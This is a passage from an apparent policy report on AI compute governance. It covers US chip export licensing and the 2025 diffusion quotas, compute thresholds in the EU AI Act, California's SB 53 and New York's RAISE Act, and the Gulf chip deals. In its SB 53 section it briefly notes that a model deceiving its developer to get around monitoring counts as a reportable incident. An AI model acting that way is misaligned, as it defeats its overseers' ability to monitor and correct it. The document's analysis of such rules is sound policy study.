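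The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS considers them less of a security threat. But the same chips can run a recommender system one week and train a language model the next, so an operator relying on the exemption has to know something about what its customer is running.

The rule's separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies regardless of who will eventually use the chips. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. Commerce also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with consequences including import restrictions and tighter export rules.

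### How far a licence replaced the identity check

The November 2026 rule partly served the purpose of the abandoned identification duty. It requires chip exporters, data centres and foreign foundries to investigate whom a data centre serves and who owns those customers. Without this information, a seller cannot tell whether it needs a licence. The January 2026 policy on H200 sales similarly required applicants to list certain remote users. In both cases, companies collect identities mainly to find out whether a restriction applies, and the government sees them mainly when somebody applies for a licence.

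The two measures cover rather different parts of the market, however:

| | January 2024 proposal | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | American cloud companies, and foreign resellers through them | Anyone exporting or transferring controlled chips abroad |
| Which customers | All foreign customers | Companies based in, or owned from, arms-embargoed countries or Macau |
| Minimum size | None for identity checks; a large model for training reports | More than 12,000,000 TPP |
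| Data centres in the United States | Covered | Apparently not covered |
| Foreign data centres with their own chips | Not covered | Covered |
| What the government receives | Yearly certifications, training reports, and customer records on request | Licence applications, and reports on exempt exports to five countries |

The licence requirement sets a much lower size threshold. At full 16-bit speed, 758 H100s would take more than four years to perform the 10^26 operations in the 2023 order's test for a reportable model, and at 40 per cent of that speed they would take more than ten. The licence requirement also applies to operators like Megaspeed, which the 2024 proposal would have covered only if they resold American cloud services.

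Nothing has replaced the proposed identification duty for data centres in the United States, which is the largest of the remaining gaps. The new rule applies to exports and transfers abroad, so it does not cover chips installed in Virginia, for example. A Chinese company renting 5,000 H100s there would have had to identify itself under the 2024 proposal, but its provider does not appear to need a licence now. The Remote Access Security Act could give BIS the power to require one.

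The government arguably lacked legal power more than information, which explains fairly well why officials chose a licence requirement. Researchers and journalists had already found that Chinese companies were renting chips on a large scale, and a list of those customers would not have stopped them. But the licence requirement depends on somebody knowing who the customers are, so officials may still have needed an identification duty.

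For example, a Chinese developer could rent 750 H100s from each of ten unconnected foreign operators. That would give it 7,500 chips, more than three times as many as DeepSeek reported using for V3. If the operators had no other Chinese customers, none would exceed the limit or need to know about the others. Training one model across ten sites is difficult, but the developer could easily use them for separate experiments or to serve a finished model. The 2024 proposal would not have covered this arrangement either, since it did not apply to foreign-owned data centres or, in most cases, to training on that scale. A duty to report large customers to a central register could reveal the arrangement, but neither measure included one.

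BIS could still learn a good deal from the first applications by existing data centres about which Chinese companies rent chips abroad and how many chips they rent. The applications would not cover operators that stay under the limit or decide not to apply.

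## Reporting thresholds in the EU AI Act and in US state laws

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require developers of very large AI models to report to a public authority. The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and the two state laws start at 10^26. These laws use compute mainly to decide which developers have to report. The reports cover models and safety practices, and none of the three laws requires anyone to tell a government who owns a computing cluster or where it is.

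### The EU threshold

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and are built into other companies' products. Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission must amend this figure when technical progress makes that necessary, but the text as of 27 July 2026 on its *Article 51* page still has the same figure.

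According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer has two weeks to notify the Commission after a model crosses the threshold or it becomes known that the model will. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that this duty extends to the planning stage, because companies allocate computing time for large training runs well in advance. The Commission should therefore learn of most runs before they begin. Under the quarterly deadlines BIS proposed in 2024, a short run could have finished before its report was due.

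The notification must include the estimated training compute and the method behind the estimate, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* explains. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) have an annex on the calculation, which offers two methods. The first starts from the hardware:

operations = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved

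For 10,000 H100s running for 30 days at 40 per cent of their peak, this gives:

10,000 × (2.59 × 10^6) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 1.02 × 10^25

The other method estimates the number of operations used to train a standard language model as about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. A developer using this method could presumably meet the notification duty without mentioning its chips.

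Most developers of general-purpose models, including smaller ones, must also keep technical documentation that the authorities can request. It covers the compute used in training, the training time, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption.

Meeting the threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its number of users and benchmark results. After six months, a developer with new reasons can ask the Commission to reassess a designation. The Commission must publish a list of the models with systemic risk.

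### How the Commission has used its powers

These duties began on 2 August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to make models that were already on the market comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. During the first year, the Commission could not impose penalties. Its AI Office received information from developers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them about how they handled systemic risks.

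Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, get access to a model for testing, require safety measures, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office still prefers to start with dialogue with developers and holds the new powers in reserve. A recall enforces a rule by taking a model off the market, but it does not take away the developer's compute.

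The Commission has also set up procedures for formal cases. Its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets companies that build on someone else's model report suspected violations. Procedural rules published on EUR-Lex let a developer answer preliminary findings in writing before the Commission fines it. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have fined a developer or forced a model off the market under these provisions.

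A court could still disagree with how the European Commission counts compute. The *General FAQ* acknowledges that the Commission's guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### California and New York

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The law applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations, a total that includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Frontier developers are "large" and have extra duties if they and their affiliates had more than $500 million in combined revenue the year before.

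Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model, with basic facts such as its intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if anyone is in imminent danger. A large developer must in addition:

- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it
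- summarise its risk assessments in each release report
- send the Office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, normally every three months

The internal-use summaries could give the state information about powerful models that a company has not released. Incident reports will probably be rare, because the law defines incidents narrowly. Most kinds of qualifying incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also qualify. A model that broke into another company's computers without hurting or deceiving anyone might not.

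Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation and apply only to large developers. A start-up with billions in investment but no sales could therefore train a model above the threshold, fail to report an incident, and face no civil penalty under this part of the law.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Earlier versions used a threshold of $100 million in training costs, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. After Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, lawmakers brought it closer to California's law by replacing a compute-based definition of a large developer with the $500 million revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. They also cut the maximum penalties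 by 90 per cent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* keeps the 10^26 threshold for models and copies most of California's duties. It allows only 72 hours for incident reports, which go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. A large developer must also file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. A private company must list everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of it, but no developer has to list its data centres. However, the office can consider further reporting requirements by regulation if they would help safety and transparency, so it might be able to ask about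 compute without a new law.

In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office announced a suit against OpenAI on 15 November, alleging that the company misled and endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. SB 53 forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the suit may rest on other laws.

### Federal attempts to override the states

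Congress could override both state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a long moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Republicans tried again to block state AI laws that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). The law firm Jones Walker notes that President Trump then signed an executive order against state AI regulation, days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. A president cannot repeal state laws, but Trump used the order to direct the Justice Department to challenge them in court.

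The proposals of 2026 would replace state duties with federal ones. A bipartisan House draft from June would override state laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks, while states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). That wording seems to fit SB 53 and the RAISE Act closely. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about advanced AI (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*).

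A Senate draft went further in September. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Neither draft appears to have become law by early December.

A single national rule would be simpler for developers, and both states have prepared for one by letting companies meet their incident-reporting duties through an equivalent federal standard that the state has approved. The case for keeping the state laws in the meantime is that they have already been enacted. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes California as starting with transparency, to build up evidence for later regulation, while the federal debate has stalled.

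### What governments learn about compute

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
| Further test for the fullest duties | None | Revenue over $500m | Revenue over $500m |
| Must developers notify the government of a planned training run? | Yes | No | No |
| Must they report the amount of training compute? | Yes | No | No |
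| Must anyone report the owner or location of a cluster? | No | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15m if higher | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m |
| In force | August 2025, with penalties from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The EU thus gets a compute figure for each of the largest models. California and New York can infer only that a developer filing as a frontier developer has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a model. None of the laws would routinely reveal a large cluster that its owner used to serve finished models or train many smaller ones. A developer that rented its chips would not have to name the cloud company in its reports.

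The thresholds are hard to police because developers calculate their own training compute. A developer that used 1.1 × 10^26 operations but claimed 9 × 10^25 would escape both state laws. An official who knew that the company had run 50,000 H100s for two months would have reason to doubt the claim, since those chips could perform about 10^26 operations in that time at 40 per cent of peak. The 2023 federal order's duty to report clusters could have made such a check possible for the largest sites.

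California's lawmakers seem to have recognized this difficulty, because they told the state's Department of Technology to consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered before it recommends changes to the definitions. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. Until then, the state depends largely on whistleblowers, and SB 53 protects certain safety employees who report violations. The European Commission is in a better position because it can demand information, probably including where a developer trained its model.

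### Energy reports from European data centres

The EU collects information about data centres under a different law, the 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive. The directive covers sites whose installed computing equipment can draw at least 500 kilowatts, except those used only for defence and civil protection. Under detailed rules from 2024, operators report every year to a European database on each site's owner, operator, location, installed power, and energy and water use. The first reports were due in September 2024.

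The 500-kilowatt threshold is low for AI. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 500 kilowatts can run roughly 400 of the chips. A cluster at the 2023 US order's threshold, with about 101,000 H100s, would need around 130 megawatts. Any European site that size should therefore be in the database, along with many much smaller ones.

The reports do not separate AI from other computing. A bank's server hall and an AI training cluster look much the same in them if both draw 20 megawatts. Operators report a measure of server capacity, but it comes from a benchmark designed for ordinary servers, and they need not disclose the number or type of AI chips, how the chips are connected, or who the customers are. The authorities also keep each site's figures confidential and publish only totals. Officials could use the database to list sites large enough to train a frontier model,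 but they would then have to ask each operator what was inside.

### Is training compute still the right threshold?

Efficient training can keep a strong model below a threshold. DeepSeek's V3, which was too small for the reporting duties in the 2023 US order, also fell short of the EU's. It uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

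The compute used to train DeepSeek's V3 was a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning to turn V3 into R1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo et al., 2025) puts the cost of this further training at about $294,000. R1 came close to OpenAI's best released reasoning model of the time in mathematics and programming, so a model near the frontier in early 2025 was probably under both thresholds.

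The second problem, which R1 also illustrates, is that a model can do better when it uses more compute on each answer. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that a rapid shift towards this use of compute would derail governance based on training compute. Ord distinguishes compute used when customers run a model from compute used when a company runs models internally to train better ones. The EU and California count much of the second kind, because their totals include later stages of training, but they do not count the first. If a developer trained a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and then let it use a hundred times as much compute on each question, the model could become considerably more capable without coming any closer to a threshold.

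Fixed thresholds can also cover too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. They found that a threshold set relative to the largest training run so far would cover a much steadier number, about 14 to 16 new models a year. But developers could then find it harder to know in advance whether a model would be covered, since that would depend on what their competitors had trained.

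Defenders of the thresholds reply, as they did for the 2023 order, that compute is only a first filter. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, call it the best available way to pick out models for closer scrutiny, but do not think compute alone should determine what safety measures a model needs.

Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can designate a capable model that was trained with little compute and exempt a harmless one that was trained with a lot. California and New York have no such procedure, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations stays outside their laws, however capable it is, unless the legislature changes the definition.

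The defence is also a weaker answer to Ord. The compute used to answer questions varies from one customer to the next, and nobody knows the total when a model is released, so a similar threshold for it would be difficult to write. But a company that runs a model intensively for millions of customers needs many chips, and a duty to report large clusters would reveal those chips whether the company used them for training or for answering questions.

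## Country quotas in the January 2025 diffusion framework

The reporting laws in Europe, California and New York do not limit how much compute developers use. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS tried to set limits for most of the world. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions for close allies, and gave most countries a quota worth about 50,000 H100s over three years. The Trump administration dropped the quotas two days before companies had to comply, so they never took practical effect. The administration then negotiated large chip sales one country at a time.

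### Three groups of countries

AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces the regulatory text, which sorted countries into three groups.

The favoured group consisted of the United States and 18 others. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands and four Nordic countries (Norway, Sweden, Denmark and Finland). The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. Companies from these countries could have imported as many chips as they wanted into any of them under a licence exception, which is a standing permission to export without applying for a licence. Each buyer would have had to sign a certificate promising, among other things, not to pass the chips to companies from outside the group without permission.

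Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, were at the other extreme. BIS would presumptively deny export licenses for them, as it already did for China.

All other countries, more than 100 in total, had a quota. These capped countries included India, Israel, Poland, Singapore, Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates and Yemen.

A company's treatment depended on its ultimate parent as well as its location. Volvo, a Swedish carmaker with a Chinese majority owner, would have counted as Chinese, according to SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*. An Indian company building a data centre in Germany could not have used the exception for favoured countries.

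### The quota and the ways around it

Each capped country could import chips with a combined TPP of 790,000,000. In H100s, that is:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900 chips

Each country's quota covered 2025 to 2027 as a whole, and chips exported before 2025 did not count towards it. BIS would presume approval until a country reached its quota and refuse applications after that. Every applicant had to attach a purchase order, and licences would generally last one year instead of the usual four, which made it harder to reserve part of a quota without a real order. The framework did not specify how to divide a quota among buyers in the same country, so the chips would probably have gone to whoever applied first.

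A government could double its country's quota by giving assurances to the United States. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it would have to align its export controls, clean energy policy and technology security with American ones. The framework included a list of countries that had given such assurances, but it was empty when BIS published the framework.

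Three other routes did not use up the quota:

| Route | Limit | In H100s | Limit applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country quota | 790,000,000 TPP for 2025–27 | 49,900 | All licensed buyers in a country together |
| Country quota with assurances | 1,580,000,000 TPP for 2025–27 | 99,800 | The same |
| Small orders | 26,900,000 TPP a year | 1,700 | Each buyer, including its parent and sister companies |
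| National validated end user | 5,064,000,000 TPP by 2027 | 320,000 | Each approved company in each country |
| Universal validated end user | 7% of the company's compute in any one capped country, 25% in all of them | Depends on the company | Each approved company |

Small orders needed no licence. The buyer certified that it was within its annual limit of about 1,700 H100s, and the exporter sent BIS a copy of the certification within 30 days. Exporters also had to tell BIS in advance about shipments of 3,200,000 TPP, or about 200 H100s. A university or hospital would rarely need more than the annual limit, so most ordinary buyers could have ignored the country quota.

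The other two routes were for data centre operators that BIS had approved in advance, known as validated end users. A national authorisation covered one company in one country, and its limit rose every quarter until 2027. The limits were set in TPP, but nearly all of them convert to round numbers of H100s. They started at 40,000 in early 2025, rose by 20,000 a quarter to 120,000 in early 2026, and then rose by 50,000 a quarter to 320,000. BIS seems to have chosen the limits in H100s and converted them to TPP afterwards.

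Approved operators had to have round-the-clock guards or intrusion detection, meet American government cybersecurity standards, and run background checks on staff with unescorted access. They also had to remove Chinese AI chips and certain Chinese networking equipment from their supply chains. The text is inconsistent about whether a company could get national status without an agreement between its government and the United States. Under one provision, BIS "may" seek assurances from that government before granting the status, while the guidelines make an agreement a condition for companies from capped countries.

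Only companies from favoured countries could get universal status. A single authorisation would have let such a company build data centres almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries, subject to the percentage limits in the table. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States. A company that wanted to place the full 25 per cent in capped countries would have had to spread it across at least four of them, because each could hold no more than 7 per cent.

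### What Malaysia could have imported

Malaysia shows how much the routes could add up to. Its data centres had a capacity of 100 megawatts in 2023 and were on course for about 3.5 gigawatts by 2027, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*. Suppose that ten unrelated Malaysian buyers each placed the largest permitted small order every year, that one operator got national status, and that one American cloud company with the equivalent of 2 million H100s worldwide got universal status. By the end of 2027 Malaysia could have imported:

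| Route | Calculation | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Country quota | 790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 | 49,900 |
| Small orders | 10 buyers × 3 years × 1,700 | 51,000 |
| One national validated end user | 5,064,000,000 ÷ 15,824 | 320,000 |
| One universal validated end user | 7% × 2,000,000 | 140,000 |
| Total | | About 561,000 |

The country quota accounted for less than a tenth of the total. A country could exceed that total, because the framework did not limit the number of small buyers or approved operators there. The quota mainly restricted companies that wanted thousands of chips but could not get approval or did not want to meet the conditions. It also gave large operators a strong reason to apply for approval.

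These amounts would still have fallen short of Malaysia's plans. CSIS reports that nearly half of the capacity projected for 2027 was suited to the newest Nvidia hardware. At roughly 130 megawatts per 100,000 H100s, that share could power about 1.3 million chips, more than twice the total in the table. Malaysia could have used all of it only if BIS had approved several more operators.

### Reports and refusals

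The framework mainly allocated chips, but BIS could not have applied the limits without knowing where the chips were. Twice a year, approved operators had to report to BIS the quantities and types of chips at each facility and any chips they had lost, damaged, moved or resold. National operators also had to list their current customers. Universal operators had to notify BIS 180 days before shipping chips to a new site and 60 days before moving them between countries.

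Since the percentage limits applied to a company's total compute, American cloud companies with universal status would have had to report their chips in the United States too. The 2023 executive order was meant to collect similar information by requiring owners to report large clusters. The framework would have made reporting a condition of building abroad, although universal operators would not have had to name their customers.

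Applicants for national status also had to explain how they would verify that chips stayed in the approved country. One method suggested in the text was to use "ping times to nearby secure servers", the location check later proposed under the Chip Security Act. BIS would have learned less about companies buying under the ordinary quota, because it would have had their licence applications and purchase orders but no regular reports on what happened to the chips afterwards.

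BIS could enforce the framework in two ways. It would refuse further licences once a country reached its quota, even if the buyers had done nothing wrong. It could also revoke an approved operator's status or deny it more chips if the operator broke the conditions, which is a clear case of withholding compute to uphold a rule.

BIS also introduced the first American export control on model weights. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and BIS would presume denial of licence applications for users from outside the favoured countries. Companies could still publish their weights. The control exempted any model trained with less compute than it would take to match the best published model, so the effective threshold would have risen as open models improved. The control is related to enforcement, but it restricted access to the weights produced with compute rather than to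 compute itself.

It was an important part of the framework because the quotas alone would not have kept large-scale training out of the capped countries. If a country put its whole quota of H100s into one cluster and ran it at 40 per cent of peak speed, training a model with 10^26 operations would take:

10^26 ÷ (49,900 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4) ≈ 5.1 × 10^6 seconds, or 59 days

A national operator with 320,000 H100s could train a controlled model in about nine days. BIS therefore barred approved operators from training controlled models without permission in capped countries or for customers from those countries. The ban did not apply to a company that bought its chips under the ordinary quota and trained a model for itself. That company would have needed a licence only to export the weights or transfer them to someone else.

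### The case for quotas

The framework's supporters wanted to keep the most advanced AI development in the United States and allied countries while letting American companies sell chips and build data centres elsewhere. The White House presented the country quota as fairly generous because it left room for foreign governments, healthcare providers and local businesses. BIS said in its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that a three-year schedule would give companies predictability.

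The quotas were also a response to smuggling. BIS could not inspect every buyer, so it proposed to limit how many chips reached countries where someone might resell them to China. CSIS, which criticised much of the framework, calls this "an admission of the practical limits of enforcement". The quotas would have left fewer spare chips in circulation, and the largest buyers would have had to accept audits and disclose more about their business.

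The Megaspeed case has strengthened this argument since January 2025. The company reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Singapore's whole quota was equivalent to 49,900 H100s. Under the framework, a company buying on that scale would have needed national status, and BIS would have received its customer list and a count of its chips every six months. Megaspeed could have lied, but BIS would still have had figures to check against Nvidia's sales records.

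The framework would also have made it easier for some countries to buy chips. Since 2023, buyers in much of the Middle East and Central Asia had needed a licence for any controlled AI chip. Under the framework, they could have placed small orders without one.

### Objections from allies, cloud companies and Nvidia

Allied governments objected most to the choice of favoured countries. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were on the list, which left out Poland, Greece, Portugal and the Baltic states. EU officials feared losing access to chips they needed, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). CSIS suspects that BIS chose governments whose export controls closely matched the American ones, which would explain why even loyal allies were missing. Such a criterion is reasonable for a rule about diversion,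 but it was hard for a country like Poland to accept, since it had strongly supported American security policy after Russia invaded Ukraine.

The quota was also the same for every capped country, whatever its size. India's came to one H100 for every 29,000 people, and Switzerland's to one for every 180. Government assurances could have doubled both quotas, but the ratio between their per-person shares would have stayed the same. *Computational Resource Control*, from the Indian defence research institute MP-IDSA, sets out separate allowances for approved operators. India could have imported far more through these operators, but their allowances depended on approval from Washington.

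CSIS also argued that the quotas would become tighter in practice as chips improved. The quota of 790,000,000 TPP equals only about 13,200 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. It would still have allowed the same total computing power, but less relative to what developers in the United States were using. BIS probably intended this relative decline. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS set the limits for national operators about one generation behind what it thought the most advanced models would require.

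The percentage limits favoured the largest cloud companies. A company with the equivalent of 2 million H100s could have put 140,000 in Malaysia, while one with 200,000 could have put only 14,000. A company that had reached the 7 per cent limit in a country would have had to install about 13 chips elsewhere for each one it added there. CSIS expected Oracle's planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia to exceed the limit. Ken Glueck, an Oracle executive, published three increasingly critical posts about the framework between December 2024 and February 2025.

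The limits were less of a problem for the industry as a whole. CSIS cites SemiAnalysis data showing that the United States already had more than half of AI data centre capacity, and the favoured countries together more than three-quarters. The framework would have held large companies to roughly the existing distribution. Microsoft seemed likely to benefit, but it still urged the new administration to lift the quantity limits on capped countries while keeping the security standards.

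Nvidia, which had a commercial interest in selling more chips, opposed the framework from the start. In January 2025, Ned Finkle, its vice-president for government affairs, called it "misguided" and complained that officials had drafted it in secret. He also argued that it would control technology already found in ordinary gaming computers, but this argument was weak because the framework kept a separate exception for chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia celebrates dumping of Biden-era AI chip export rules* reports that Nvidia welcomed the end of the framework.

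The most serious objection was that the quotas would push countries away from American technology. In the short term, these countries had few alternatives. CSIS put Huawei one or two generations behind Nvidia, and Huawei could not make enough chips even for China. CSIS worried more that capped countries might gradually cooperate on a less advanced but independent supply of AI. They might also turn to open models, whose leading suppliers were Chinese, partly because the control on weights did not cover them. The risk was real but would have taken years to develop, and BIS had set the quotas only until 2027 and planned annual reviews of later ones.

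### How the framework ended

BIS (2025) had received 67 comments on the framework by mid-May, when companies were due to start complying. On 13 May it announced that it would rescind the framework and promised a replacement "in the future". A spokesperson had promised a "much simpler rule" a few days earlier.

On the same day, BIS warned companies that using certain advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend processors, could violate American export controls, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The threat of penalties partly addressed the fear that other countries would switch to Chinese hardware.

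BIS was slow to replace the framework. It sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Officially, the project was to rescind parts of the framework and then issue a more streamlined one.

Meanwhile the framework stayed in the regulations, although BIS was not enforcing it. It had moved part of the 2023 licence requirement for companies with Chinese parents to another section, and companies asked BIS whether the older requirement still applied (Holland & Knight, 2026). BIS confirmed in May 2026 that it still applied. For a year, some exporters had been unsure about one of the main protections against Chinese companies buying chips through subsidiaries abroad.

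The same month, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) answered Senator Warren's question about whether the 2025 press release was itself a rule. It concluded that the decision not to enforce the framework was a rule, because it applied to every exporter and changed official policy. Commerce should therefore have sent it to Congress before it took effect, though GAO's ruling did not revive the quotas. Commerce had argued that the press release was only the first step towards a formal rescission. GAO accepted this for the planned rescission but not for the order to stop enforcement, which was already final.

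In its November 2026 rule, BIS removed most of the framework, including the worldwide licence requirement, the quotas and the control on model weights. It kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for chips. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS also kept the licence exception for companies that develop, make or store chips for customers outside the embargoed countries. These provisions help BIS control foreign-made chips and help manufacturers move them through the supply chain, but neither limits how many a country can buy.

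The November rule again requires Malaysian companies to apply for a licence, with no published quota for their country. Because the rule exempts American companies, Oracle no longer faces a 7 per cent limit.

### Chip deals with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia

On 15 May 2025, the day companies would have had to start complying with the framework, President Trump was in Abu Dhabi for the announcement of a new AI campus. The Emirati company G42 would build the campus with American partners, and it would eventually have five gigawatts of capacity, enough to power nearly 4 million H100s. Press reports described a preliminary agreement under which the Emirates could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. About a fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there.

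In return, according to the White House, the Emirates promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as their own. They also promised to align their national security rules with American ones and guard against diversion. Under the framework, the United States had sought similar security assurances but not investment.

The Saudi arrangements centred on Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Nvidia announced in May 2025 that Humain would build data centres for several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300s. These were commercial plans, and Humain still needed American export licences.

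Approvals came more slowly and in smaller amounts. In November 2025, Commerce authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. It published few details of those requirements. The figures implied by the CSIS conversion, of about 60,000 TPP per GB300, allow a comparison with the framework:

| | GB300s | Equivalent in H100s |
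|---|---|---|
| Basic country quota, 2025–27 | 13,200 | 49,900 |
| National validated end user, limit at end of 2025 | 26,400 | 100,000 |
| Approved for each of G42 and Humain, November 2025 | 35,000 | 133,000 |
| National validated end user, limit in 2027 | 84,400 | 320,000 |
| G42's reported share, per year | 100,000 | 379,000 |
| Reported total for the Emirates, per year | 500,000 | 1.9 million |

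If all the chips were GB300s, as assumed in the reported totals, G42's share for a single year would exceed everything a national operator could have installed in one country by 2027. The November 2025 approvals were much closer to the framework's limits. G42 and Humain each got about a third more than a national operator could have had at the end of 2025, but less than it could have had by the middle of 2026. CSIS had expected the Emirates to be well placed for national status, partly because of Microsoft's existing partnership with G42.

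The two approaches therefore differed less in these first amounts than in how the government decided them. The framework set the same limits and conditions for every capped country and published them in advance. A negotiated deal can reflect what a country offers and how much the United States trusts it, so the Emirates need not get the same amount as Yemen. It also gives American officials more leverage, because they can approve chips in stages as the buyer keeps its promises. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether the conditions are adequate, and other governments do not know what they would have to offer for the same treatment.

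These deals are still allocation, since the government decides which companies get chips and how many. They depend on the licences that BIS requires for chips going to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

### The American AI Exports Program

The administration also created a general programme to promote exports. An executive order of July 2025 directed the Commerce Department to support sales of complete packages of American AI technology. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) gives the details and invites groups of companies to apply between April and June 2026.

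Each group had to offer products or services in five areas:

- chips, servers, cloud services and other infrastructure
- data processing and labelling
- AI models
- security for the models and systems
- applications for particular uses, such as healthcare or education

An American company had to lead the group, and no member, subcontractor or local partner could come from a "country of concern". The group had to name at least one target market but did not need a buyer. Commerce would presume that a package had enough American content if at least 51 per cent of its hardware value came from manufacturing in the United States. That share could be difficult to reach for packages built around chips made in Taiwan, but missing it did not disqualify a proposal.

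Commerce would approve any proposal it considered in the national interest, without a scoring formula or a fixed number of places. Officials would promote the package to foreign buyers, and the group could get faster review of its licence applications and referrals for government financing. Approval did not guarantee a licence, a loan or a sale. Commerce intended to decide within 60 days of receiving a complete proposal, so decisions on the last applications should have been due by about September 2026.

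The programme decides which sellers get official support. It does not set how many chips each country can get, but it could still affect who gets compute, because a country that buys an approved package might receive its chips sooner than one that does not. Buyers do not have to report how many chips they already have. Consortia must describe their export compliance and security measures, which gives Commerce some information about planned sales, but much less than the framework's twice-yearly chip accounts.

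The clearest numerical limit on American chip exports is now the 50 per cent cap for China in the January 2026 policy, published in the Federal Register. The countries capped under the January 2025 framework have no equivalent limit, although many of their companies still need a licence.

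## Public computing programmes as a form of allocation

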